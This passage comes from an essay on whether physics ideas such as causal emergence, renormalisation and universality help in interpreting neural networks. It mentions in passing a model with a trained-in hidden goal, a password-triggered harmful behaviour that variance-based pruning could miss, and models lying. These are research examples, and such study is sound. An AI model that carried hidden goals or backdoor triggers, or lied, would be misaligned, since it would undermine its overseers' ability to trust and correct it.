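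The graphs revealed a complicated mechanism. Krakauer and colleagues quote the Anthropic researchers on the "massive complexity" behind a model's responses, even in relatively simple contexts. A faithful description apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Krakauer and colleagues compare this to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an absurdly complicated way, and use the comparison to argue that language models lack the economy of human intelligence.

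The remark is weaker evidence against a higher-level theory. A faithful graph of the collisions in a litre of air would also be overwhelmingly large, but the gas law works because the pressure hardly depends on its details. For a language model, researchers need to know which parts of the graph they can merge or ignore and still predict the outputs they care about. The remark suggests they can't ignore much if they want to reproduce the whole computation, but they may need far less detail to predict something more limited, such as which language the model will answer in.

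An attribution graph is therefore a partial description of a model. It can explain why the model gave a particular answer, and researchers can test that explanation by intervening on the graph's features. But a graph for one prompt doesn't provide a law for other prompts. To turn a collection of graphs into an effective theory, researchers would have to find a pattern that many of the graphs share, say which prompts it covers, and measure how often it fails on new prompts.

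### Measuring causal emergence

Some researchers have tried to measure whether a higher-level description of a system is better than a detailed one, without first deciding what the system is for. The best-known measure is effective information. Hoel (2016) uses it in *When the map is better than the territory* to argue that a higher-level description can be more informative about causes than the full micro-description. He calls this causal emergence.

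To calculate effective information, one puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and measures how much its next state depends on the choice. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If H is uncertainty in bits, then

effective information = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the present one)

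For example, a system might have four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three at random, each with probability 1/3. If it is in state 4, it stays there. If all four starting states are equally likely, all four next states are too, so the first term is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the system starts in state 4, the next state is certain. If it starts in one of the other three, which happens ¾ of the time, the uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The effective information is therefore 2 − ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 0.81 bits.

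We can group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call state 4 B. Each of these two states always leads to itself. If someone starts the system in A and B equally often, the next state always identifies the starting state, so the effective information is 1 bit. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figures for an example of this kind and reports causal emergence of 0.19 bits.

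The gain can be much larger. Hoel finds that in a system with eight states, seven of which mix at random, grouping those seven together raises effective information from about 0.55 bits to 1. In the same kind of system with a thousand states, grouping would raise it from about 0.01 bits to 1, since the grouped version has 1 bit no matter how many states the detailed one has.

Some groupings reduce effective information. Grouping states 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 would lower it to about 0.08 bits in the four-state system. This grouping also fails the commuting test, because the chance of staying in the second group is 1/3 from state 3 but 1 from state 4, so no single rule for the group can be right for both. Grouping the three mixing states into A passes the test because they always stay in A.

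But Zhang and colleagues warn that the grouping with the most effective information can merge states that have different effects, so the result depends on whether the system is coarse-grained before or after it evolves. To prevent this, Hoel later discarded groupings that behave inconsistently with the detailed system, in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025). *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) instead requires the summary states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy.

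### The gain depends on how one chooses the starting states

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the gain comes from changing the starting probabilities, and calls the whole effect "a normalization issue". If the four detailed states are equally likely starting points, the system starts in A three-quarters of the time, but the calculation for the grouped system starts in A half the time. Aaronson makes this point with an eight-state system.

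The four-state example shows that he is right about the arithmetic. When both levels use matching probabilities, they carry the same information:

| Chance of starting in state 1, 2 or 3 | Information at the detailed level | Information after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 9/10 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

The reported gain comes from comparing the detailed figure in the second row with the grouped figure in the first. When the probabilities match, grouping can never increase the information, because the detailed state determines the group. In this example grouping also loses no information, so A and B are a good summary.

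Hoel uses equal probabilities so that the result depends only on the system's causal structure, much as a randomised trial separates a drug's effect from patients' habits of taking it. He also suggests that nature may sometimes act on a system in a way that suits a higher level. In *a primer on causal emergence*, written for general readers of The Intrinsic Perspective, he attributes Aaronson's criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory. Aaronson replies in an update to his post that the probabilities at the two levels should still match.

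Another defence is that causal emergence doesn't depend on one measure. *Consilience in Causation* found it with more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields and under many different assumptions, so it is unlikely to be a peculiarity of effective information. However, Hoel says that such measures all build on sufficiency (how reliably a cause produces its effect) and necessity (how rarely the effect occurs without that cause), so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures would be.

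Hoel bases his 2025 version on these two quantities or generalisations of them. He acknowledges criticism of the equal probabilities but still weights the states of each level equally. One of his scores divides effective information by the maximum possible for a system with that many states. The four-state system has a score of 0.41 (0.81 out of a possible 2 bits), and the grouped one has a score of 1 (1 out of a possible 1 bit).

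Grouping still raises this score from 0.41 to 0.81 even if the probabilities must match, because the summary carries the same 0.81 bits with two states instead of four. So the score can measure how efficiently a description carries information, which is useful for comparing descriptions, but a higher score doesn't mean that the summary predicts anything the parts do not.

Hoel would reply that prediction isn't the same as causation. The exact positions of the molecules in a room are enough to predict that a thermostat will read 20 °C, but they aren't necessary, because many other arrangements would produce the same reading. This is a good reason to give the temperature as the cause. Bedau makes essentially the same point about glider guns, and it doesn't depend on how the states are weighted.

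### Information that no single part carries

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, object that Hoel's method may count transitions that a system never makes. They instead propose a measure based on synergy, information that several parts carry together but none carries alone.

The simplest example from Rosas and colleagues is a row of units that are each on or off. The row changes at random at each step, but whether the number of "on" units is odd or even tends to stay the same. Suppose it stays the same nine times out of ten. Knowing whether the number is odd or even then provides about 0.53 bits of information about the next step, whereas knowing the state of any one unit provides none. They call this odd-or-even property causally emergent because it predicts the system's future in a way that no single unit can.

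A shortcut for larger systems is to take the information that a summary provides about its own future and subtract the information that each part provides about that same future. A positive result is enough to establish emergence. In collisions between small patterns in the Game of Life, the types of pattern present at the start scored 0.99 as predictors of the types present after a thousand time steps. The individual cells scored about 0.41 in total, which leaves 0.58. The result was also positive for a flocking model and for recordings from 64 electrodes on the brain of a macaque reaching for something.

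This version avoids Aaronson's objection because it only requires a summary to predict better than the parts taken separately, not better than the complete detailed state. However, the answer depends on what one counts as a part. For example, two units could be described by the state of the first and whether the two match. Whether they match is the odd-or-even property, which is now one of the parts, so the synergy disappears. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Greater than the parts*, accept this and reply that any account of wholes and parts should depend on what the parts are.

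That reply is reasonable, but it matters a great deal for neural networks because interpretability researchers often switch from neurons to features. A property could count as emergent relative to the neurons but not the features, even if the network and its outputs stay the same.

Redundancy is another problem, because the short-cut counts repeated information every time it appears. Suppose a network keeps track of whether a text is in French, and this yes-or-no fact perfectly predicts its own next value. That prediction is worth at most 1 bit. If 100 neurons each carry 0.1 bits about the same fact, the short-cut subtracts a total of 10 bits, so the result is at most −9. Rosas and colleagues say that a negative result is inconclusive. A network that spreads information over many neurons could easily produce one even if it had an excellent summary variable.

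### What the measures can tell us about trained networks

These measures have so far been more informative about other systems than about language models. Hoel's list of applications includes cellular automata, brain scans and gene networks. It also includes trained neural networks, but as a tool for detecting causal emergence.

The number of states is one obstacle. A layer of 100 neurons that are each either on or off has about 10³⁰ states, too many to try one by one. The number of ways to group states grows even faster, and 20 states can be grouped in more than 50 trillion ways. Researchers would have to guess a good summary first and then use the measure to check it, which is how mechanistic interpretability already works.

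The choice of starting states also matters more for a language model than for a system with four states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. Weighting all sequences equally would measure how the model responds to nonsense. Weighting them by how often people write them would be more relevant, but the result would describe the model together with its users. Anyone proposing an effective theory of a language model will have to specify which kinds of text it covers.

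A trained network can also score well for an uninteresting reason. With fixed weights and no random choices, it has no noise to remove, but Hoel shows that causal emergence can occur in a deterministic system if many states lead to the same result. In his example, a network of six simple logic gates goes from 2.43 to 3 bits after grouping. Every classifier sends many inputs to the same output. If one labels 10 out of 1,000 possible emails as spam, choosing each email equally often gives about 0.08 bits of information about the label, while choosing equally often between the "spam" group and the rest gives 1 bit. But sorting the emails into those groups requires first running the classifier on all of them.

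## Can renormalisation show which details of a network matter?

Measures of causal emergence assess a summary that someone has already proposed, whereas renormalisation produces one. Tracking how a system's laws change as renormalisation removes detail shows which details affect large-scale behaviour. Physicists know how to do this for magnets, and some researchers want to do it for neural networks.

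### Removing every second spin

A simple example is a long line of spins, each +1 or −1, in which only neighbours interact. Each neighbouring pair contributes a factor of e^K if its spins agree and e^(−K) if they differ, and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to the product of these factors. The coupling K is inversely proportional to temperature. At K = 1, neighbours are e² (about 7.4) times as likely to agree as to differ.

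We can remove the middle one of three spins by adding up the contributions from its two possible values. If the outer spins agree, the middle spin matches both or neither, and the total is e^(2K) + e^(−2K), which equals 2 cosh 2K. If they differ, the middle spin matches exactly one of them, and the total is 2. The outer spins are therefore cosh 2K times as likely to agree as to differ.

*From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a physics course text, asks at this point whether the shorter line is still the same kind of magnet with a different coupling. It is. Two neighbours with coupling K' are e^(2K') times as likely to agree as to differ, so e^(2K') must equal cosh 2K, which gives

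K' = ½ ln cosh 2K

If K starts at 1, removing every second spin lowers it to about 0.66. Doing so again gives 0.35, and then 0.11.

The shorter line still describes the surviving spins exactly. The average product of two neighbouring spins is tanh K, which is 0.76 at K = 1. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (Singh and Singh, 2024) shows that each step squares this average. After three steps it is 0.11, which is the correct average for spins eight places apart in the original line.

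### Fixed points, relevance and universality

A fixed point is a set of laws that a renormalisation step leaves unchanged. The line of spins has one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and another at infinite K (absolute zero), where they all agree. Repeated steps reduce any coupling in between towards 0. So at any temperature above absolute zero, the spins look independent at large enough distances, and the line has no phase transition.

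Nelson and Fisher (1975), in *Soluble Renormalization Groups and Scaling Fields for Low-Dimensional Ising Systems*, call a quantity relevant if it grows under repeated steps near a fixed point, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays the same. Whether a quantity is relevant depends on the fixed point. Near absolute zero, the odds that two neighbouring spins point in opposite directions are tiny, but they double at each step because each new link spans two old ones. A weak magnetic field also doubles, because each surviving spin stands for two aligned ones, so temperature and field are both relevant there. Near zero coupling (K = 0), the new coupling is roughly the square of the old one, so 0.1 becomes 0.01 and the coupling is irrelevant.

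Nelson and Fisher give an example of a marginal quantity in a line of spins whose links alternate between two strengths. Removing two of every three spins preserves the alternation. Near absolute zero, linked spins have small odds of disagreeing, which differ between the two kinds of link. Each removal step triples the sum of the two odds but leaves their difference, the marginal quantity, unchanged.

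*Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* notes that a square grid of spins is more interesting than a line because its critical point is above absolute zero. Another fixed point governs the grid's behaviour at this critical point. Temperature and magnetic field are relevant near that fixed point, but most other details are not. Adding weak links between diagonal neighbours shifts the critical temperature, but the other effects of the change shrink at every renormalisation step. The two grids therefore approach the same fixed point at their own critical temperatures, where they behave alike at large scales. Universality between a fluid and a three-dimensional magnet has the same explanation.

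Removing spins from a grid is also messier. A central spin with four neighbours contributes 2 cosh 4K if all four agree, 2 cosh 2K if three do, and 2 if they split evenly. One new coupling can't reproduce all three values, so describing the remaining spins requires diagonal links and a term that involves four spins at once. Further steps add links over longer distances. Physicists can leave these out, but that makes the description inexact. The same difficulty could be much worse in a neural network, where every unit in a layer may depend on every unit in the layer before.

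### What could take the place of distance?

Physicists know which spins to group together because a magnet has a spatial layout. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) say in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* that nobody has a precise definition of scale for data or models. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues discuss several candidate definitions in a research agenda, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (February 2026).

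| Candidate | What stays in a coarse description | What one removes |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Patterns in later layers | Patterns in earlier layers |
| Variance | Directions in which data or activations vary a lot | Directions in which they vary little |
| Feature resolution | A feature for scientists | Separate features for Einstein and Turing |
| Noise level, in image generators | Overall composition and shapes | Textures and edges |
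| Length of text | Topic, speaker and tone | Grammar and the meaning of single tokens |

Depth is the oldest candidate for a network's counterpart to scale in renormalisation. In 2014 Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab argued that restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of network closely related to spin models, carry out a form of renormalisation. Greenspan and colleagues report that later work found these networks do not always recover the large-scale features physicists look for. Language models pose a further problem, because their last layers have to choose an exact token and so can't simply discard detail.

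Variance is easier to measure, and it works for some networks. In the image classifier with 128 neurons in a layer, about 30 directions carried all the useful information. But a feature with low variance can still be important. A feature that is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so a feature active in one text out of 10,000 has a variance 2,500 times smaller than one active in half of them. If the rare feature detects a password that unlocks harmful behaviour, ranking by variance would discard the feature that matters most.

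Researchers can vary how finely features are divided by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A longer list often splits a broad feature into narrower ones, as in the table's example of scientists. Greenspan and colleagues warn that this scale is a property of the autoencoder and may not match any scale in the network. Different autoencoders can also find different features in the same activations.

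Noise level is the most natural scale, but it applies to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. Training orders these stages from coarse shapes to fine texture. Greenspan and colleagues describe studies of what happens when one adds noise to an example and then removes it. Using artificial data with a known hierarchy, researchers predicted a critical amount of noise beyond which the result no longer belongs to the original class, and they confirmed this on real data. So a hierarchy of scales can yield a testable prediction, at least where training imposes the hierarchy.

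Greenspan and colleagues expect that a single natural scale, if one exists, will combine several candidates. They regard settings like network width as control parameters, which select a regime but do not give a direction in which to remove detail.

### The guarantee that scale-aware interpretability seeks

The agenda's aim is to show that, once we know the coarse features, changes confined to the discarded ones cannot alter a chosen output by more than ε. Suppose a researcher keeps 100 of 10,000 features, and the chosen output is the probability that a model gives instructions for making a poison. If this holds with ε = 0.001, the other 9,900 features could change in any way without moving that probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

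To use renormalisation to find which details of a network matter, a researcher would supply a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, the outputs she cares about and an acceptable error. The method would return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a bound on the influence of the rest. Greenspan and colleagues call this limited influence "separation of scales". The method would add a scale and an error bound to what causal abstraction already offers. They do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics.

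They think a probabilistic bound is reasonably achievable. Their ideal is a strict bound on every discarded component, as "worst-case" in the title implies, but they don't expect one soon. The difference matters for safety because an attacker may search for the improbable input on which a probabilistic bound fails. Gross and colleagues had the opposite problem, since their proofs covered the worst case but became too loose to be useful when they simplified the network.

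Renormalisation can also mislead when a quantity is dangerously irrelevant, meaning that it shrinks under renormalisation but still affects large-scale behaviour. The standard example is a magnet in more than four dimensions. Below the critical temperature, the energy cost of a magnetisation m is roughly −am² + um⁴, which is lowest when m² = a/(2u). Although u shrinks at each step, it can't be set to zero, because the energy would then keep falling as m grew and the theory would predict unlimited magnetisation. A feature of a network could likewise have a shrinking direct effect while still limiting some large-scale behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues list this among the ways their method could fail, along with choosing the wrong scale, cutoff or measure of relevance.

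Researchers can build on some working examples. One method discards combinations of weights that the data cannot determine, and researchers have used it to prune a toy autoencoder. Another describes images of handwritten digits by the correlations between their pixels. Correlations among at most three pixels at a time were enough to generate images that a classifier recognised correctly, so higher-order correlations were unnecessary for this task.

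The main tools are still proposals. Greenspan and colleagues want a toy model that shows how features combine across scales, and then a general tool for extracting such features from real models. They acknowledge that the general tool might need too much compute for the largest models, and that guarantees proved for idealised networks may weaken in real ones.

### Very wide networks as a field theory

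The agenda's most developed mathematics comes from field theory, the physics of quantities that have a value at every point, such as the temperature in a room. Here the field is the network's output, which has a value for every possible input.

In a network with one layer of N neurons, the output on a given input is the sum of N random contributions divided by √N. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of this output over random choices of weights approaches a normal distribution as N grows. Averages and pairwise correlations then fully describe the distribution, and one can split the output into patterns that vary independently. Physicists call a field with this property non-interacting. At finite width, extra terms make the patterns affect one another. The first extra term is proportional to 1/N and the next to 1/N², so for 1,000 neurons these factors are a thousandth and a millionth.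 In deep networks, these corrections build up from layer to layer, and their size depends on the ratio of depth to width.

This approach has produced useful results about how to start training. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), which Greenspan and colleagues summarise, Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin calculate how the difference between two inputs changes as it passes through an untrained network. The difference shrinks if the random weights are small and grows if they are large. At a loss of 10 per cent per layer, less than 0.003 per cent of it remains after 100 layers, while 10 per cent growth per layer increases it almost 14,000-fold unless the units saturate first. Training works better when the initial weights are near the boundary between these two phases, which the theory can be used to calculate.

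Field theory can also explain how error falls with more data. In the non-interacting limit, a network learns a fraction

λ/(λ + κ/P)

of a pattern, where λ is the pattern's variance across random networks, P is the number of training examples and κ is the amount of noise in training. With κ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the network learns half of the pattern from 100 examples and 99 per cent of it from 10,000.

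Suppose the patterns are ranked by λ, and that both λ and a pattern's contribution to the correct answer fall as 1/k², where k is the pattern's rank. The network can learn patterns up to a rank proportional to √P, and the error from the unlearned patterns is roughly one divided by that rank. With 100 times as many examples, the network learns ten times as many patterns and its error falls to about a tenth.

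*Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024) uses renormalisation to improve on this kind of estimate. The method removes the patterns that the network cannot learn, starting with the smallest λ, and tracks how they change the effective noise for the remaining patterns. When λ falls as a power of the rank, as is common in real data, the method recovers scaling laws that researchers had already measured, so it explains these laws but did not predict them. According to the paper, no known earlier comparison between layers and renormalisation had predicted how well networks generalise.

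Peraza Coppola and colleagues add weak interactions and ask whether they are relevant, meaning that they grow as one removes patterns. Each interaction in their theory has a range of growth rates instead of a single one, because networks lack the locality of ordinary matter. Most simple interactions are relevant, which weakens the hope that small details can be ignored.

Even so, two networks that differ in such an interaction become more alike as their training sets grow. With more data, the networks learn more patterns, so fewer are left to remove and the interaction grows less. This is a limited form of universality. In the magnet, removing detail shrinks the differences, whereas in these networks it magnifies them and more data limits how far that goes. Peraza Coppola and colleagues derive this result for networks only when the networks are weakly non-linear and the data follow power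 laws.

The strongest objection to the simplest wide-network limit is that networks in this limit do not learn features. Each weight moves so little during training that the network is equivalent to a linear formula applied to fixed features, which are set by its random initial weights. Such a network could not form an induction head. Greenspan and colleagues cite evidence that networks with fixed features also improve less with added computation than networks that learn features.

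A network's features can change during training even as its width goes to infinity, if its weights are scaled differently. Greenspan and colleagues describe theories of this kind of learning, including one that treats grokking as an abrupt phase transition, like boiling. Before the transition, the activations follow a normal distribution whose shape adapts smoothly to the task. During it, they follow a mixture of several normal distributions, as new features appear. These theories are closer to what interpretability researchers study, but researchers have mostly tested them on small networks and simple tasks, and they do not yet show which details of a language model can be ignored.

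### Do different networks converge?

If most details of a network are irrelevant, networks with different architectures should end up alike. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) reports something similar for image classifiers. The paper describes each network by the probabilities the network assigns to every class for every image. For 50,000 images and ten classes, that takes 450,000 independent numbers, so training traces a path through a space of 450,000 dimensions. The paths of many networks stayed close to one surface with far fewer dimensions, even though the networks differed in architecture, size, training method and initial weights.

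*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the surface has few dimensions because the task has few. Linear models, which are simple enough to solve exactly, follow similar paths. In the simplest case, the error along a direction of the data with variance λ falls as e^(−λt), where t is training time. When t = 5, less than 1 per cent of the error remains for λ = 1, but 95 per cent remains for λ = 0.01. Any such model therefore learns the high-variance directions first. If the data have only a few such directions, different models trained on the same data follow nearly the same path.

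Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a more ambitious idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) explains it, models develop increasingly similar representations as they get better at their tasks, even if their architectures differ or one learns from images and another from text. They may be converging on a shared representation of the world.

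According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues tested this by measuring whether models place similar data points close together. One way is to give an image model 1,000 photographs and a language model their captions, then find each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models. If the two lists typically share three items, the overlap is 30 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent by chance.

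*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes how much of the representation converges, and proposes an "Aristotelian" version in which models come to agree only about local neighbourhoods. After it corrected the similarity scores for chance, neighbour overlap still rose with model size, but a measure that compares all the distances together mostly stopped rising.

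In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported that agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods to the way the whole data set links up, but weakens when distances must match more closely. Two railway maps can similarly show the same connections between towns but different distances. In October, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that the correction itself could have removed the rise in the global measure. The correction applies to the highest score over many layers, and Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence for growing local agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence for one shared geometry.

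None of this establishes universality in the physicist's sense. Two networks may look alike because of a common cause, having learned from similar text and images, just as two maps of France look alike because both describe France. Protection in Laughlin's sense doesn't require a common source. A magnet and a fluid, for example, behave alike near their critical points without one. Agreement between a language model and an image model doesn't rule out a common cause, because captions and photographs describe the same objects.

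Both explanations can be partly true. In the theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, the data help determine how fast the error falls, while the growing similarity between networks with different interactions is closer to protection. Selection is another possible explanation, as it was for proteins, because developers keep the architectures and training methods that work.

A common cause would still be useful to an interpreter. If she found a feature in one model, she could look for it in another trained on similar data, although she could infer little about rare examples from the models' agreement on ordinary ones. She could also study the data directly to learn about the shared structure. To distinguish a common cause from protection, she could train one architecture on several data sets and several architectures on one data set. If the shared structure changes with the data but not with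 the architecture, a common cause is the simpler explanation. To demonstrate protection, she would have to specify a coarse-graining, vary the details it removes and show that their effects shrink at the rate the theory predicts.

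## Does the analogy help or mislead those who interpret networks?

Physicists use emergence to decide which details they can ignore. Some critics of mechanistic interpretability go further and conclude from it that researchers should stop trying to explain networks from their parts.

### The case against starting from the parts

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that people who study AI should begin with higher-level properties, as meteorologists and most psychologists do. They describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak connections and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain someone's behaviour by adding up the contributions of her neurons.

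They also doubt that a short explanation could capture everything a large model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that someone can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, a billion times less. If the short explanation were complete, they suggest, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

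The essay then reviews the field's record. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that determined a network's decision. In 2020 researchers replaced layers of a network with random values and found that the maps barely changed, so the maps could hardly have been showing what the network had learned. In 2021 other researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. A team at Google DeepMind spent months on a model with 70 billion weights and found a group of components that seemed to do one task, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

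Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, a method of finding patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing them. They think the organisation of the parts matters more than the parts themselves, because models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers.

### Does emergence make the parts uninformative?

Physics gives little reason to expect that studying the parts will fail when the whole is emergent. BCS theory explains superconductivity by how electrons interact, though no single electron is a superconductor. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues explained how the clock-addition network adds, which none of its neurons can do alone. Emergence is a good reason not to study parts in isolation, but it is not a reason to avoid studying how they interact, as circuit research tries to do.

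The weather is also a less helpful example than it seems, because forecasting programs work upwards from parts. They divide the atmosphere into cells kilometres wide and calculate how air, heat and moisture pass between neighbouring cells. The example therefore supports choosing parts of a suitable size. Features are already larger units than neurons, and a pattern in representation engineering is a direction in the activations, as a feature usually is. Much of the dispute is about which patterns to look for and whether researchers also need to know how they connect.

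The argument from length is better, but it applies only to explanations of everything a model does. The gas law fits on one line because it leaves out most of what happens in a gas. An explanation of one behaviour could also be short, even if a complete account of the model would be as long as the weights. The point about unusual cases also counts against the alternative, because a pattern across thousands of neurons is a summary too. Hendrycks and Hiscott would need to show that such a pattern accounts for unusual cases better than a circuit does.

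Their list of failures is good evidence that several methods were unreliable, but weaker evidence of why. Saliency maps failed a basic check that has nothing to do with emergence, and the pattern in BERT came from looking at too narrow a sample of text. The DeepMind result comes closer to supporting the argument, since other components must have been involved.

The experiments with missing layers suggest that redundancy, which keeps a network's behaviour stable, can also make its parts hard to study. If either of two components can supply the right answer, removing just one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the ability. Interpretability researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. A researcher who tests components one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. She could test them in groups, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups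 of three. Calling the behaviour emergent does not identify this problem or help her avoid it.

### How mechanistic researchers have changed their aims

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers skeptics that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are not discouraged from studying. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls interpretability impossible, but full access to a network doesn't guarantee that a short explanation of it exists. His examples of practical benefits are more persuasive. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for tracing an image classifier's decisions to build a better classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer.

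Others have lowered their aims. Neel Nanda, who led the clock-addition study and runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely when Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. Wiblin's summary of the interview suggests that identifying 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would still be useful alongside other safety techniques.

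Later that year the team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal. Examples include finding a hidden goal that other researchers trained into a model, and predicting which prompt change will stop an unwanted behaviour.

A team working on sparse autoencoders spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features, without knowing how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. The team learned more by testing the prediction that, if the features were the right units, a classifier using only a few of them would cope better with unfamiliar data. That prediction mostly failed. The team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's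 representation of whether it knows facts about a person.

A long-standing sceptic who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The team's experience supports doubts about complete reverse-engineering but lends little support to the argument from emergence, because the team lists more specific obstacles, such as self-repair, the persistent error of autoencoders, and the overlap of features across layers. The team also says it can't rule out success with more time, and much of its new work still involves changing a model's internals.

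In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the original goal with evidence from circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues have since found circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity that need only about six channels and neurons. To test such a circuit, they fix everything outside it at its average value over ordinary text and check that the model still does the task.

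These results come from new models trained with sparse connections, not from untangling an existing model, so the comparison is uneven. They do suggest that some of the tangle in ordinary networks comes from how developers train them rather than from the task. That is some evidence against the view that networks must be tangled to have their abilities, at least for simple behaviours. Gao also acknowledges that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

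A commenter on Gao's post objects that full understanding is unattainable even if a person only has to answer one question at a time. To be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network overturns it, which would still require all the detail. This seems right if "understanding" means certainty. Physicists don't have that certainty about a gas either, and they accept a theory that is almost always correct. Whether such a theory is acceptable for a network depends on what happens in the cases where it is wrong.

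Researchers still disagree about what interpretability should aim for, but none of the following positions depends on whether networks are emergent. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the field to judge findings by whether they lead to concrete decisions outside the field. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that under such a standard, only work that beats simpler methods on some metric will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both camps have noticed something important and missed something else.

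### Biology or physics?

Some researchers describe a choice between a biological and a physical approach to interpreting networks. In the biological approach, researchers split a model into features and circuits and catalogue them, much as biologists catalogue species and genes. Anthropic used this comparison in the title *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In the physical approach, researchers look for a few quantities and laws that hold for many models, such as scaling laws or the tendency of different networks to learn along similar paths. Supporters of this approach hope for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models.

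The biological approach has so far produced more practical tools than the physical approach, though the physical approach may yield more general results. Researchers have used features to find the causes of some errors and to change a model's style or apparent personality. But the biological approach produces millions of features, which can combine into an astronomical number of circuits that researchers must also interpret.

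The contrast between physics and biology is easy to exaggerate. Physics includes untidy subjects such as spin glasses and abrupt phase transitions, and biologists who study flocks and brains often use statistical physics. Induction heads have features of both sciences. Olsson and colleagues found them by taking transformers apart, but the same circuit appears in models of many sizes, and at least in a simplified case the time it takes to form follows a simple law. A researcher could look for laws about circuits without deciding whether the work is closer to physics or biology.

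An engineer can change the temperature of a gas and predict how the pressure will change. A summary variable for a network would be much more valuable for safety if developers could also change it easily and with predictable results. Some of the directions that researchers add to or subtract from activations come close to this, but nobody can adjust a scaling exponent to stop a model from lying.

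### When "emergence" explains nothing

The word "emergence" can itself mislead. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Futility of Emergence*, objects to the noun but not to the verb in "emerges from". He accepts the statement that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms if a specific theory of those interactions follows, because people can then judge the theory. He objects to saying only that intelligence is emergent, because this doesn't help anyone predict anything new about minds, though it may feel informative. Almost everything larger than a quark is emergent in the usual sense, so the label excludes almost nothing. One of his tests is to delete the word "emergent" from a sentence and see whether the claim changes.

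*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* (2017) answers that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" tells us more than "consciousness is a phenomenon", because it adds that consciousness arises from the interactions of simpler things that lack it. Others defend the word as a label for cases where people are confident that a property follows from the parts but can't yet work out how. *Emergence Spirals* (2025) accepts that people often use the term vaguely and proposes quantitative measures of emergence.

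These replies are partly right. Someone who says that a model's ability to write French is emergent at least denies that a single neuron has it. But that leaves almost every possible mechanism open, so Yudkowsky is still right that the word explains little. Leggett said much the same about its use in physics. Measures of emergence help only if they test a particular summary, and even when the measured value is large, we still need to know what the summary does.

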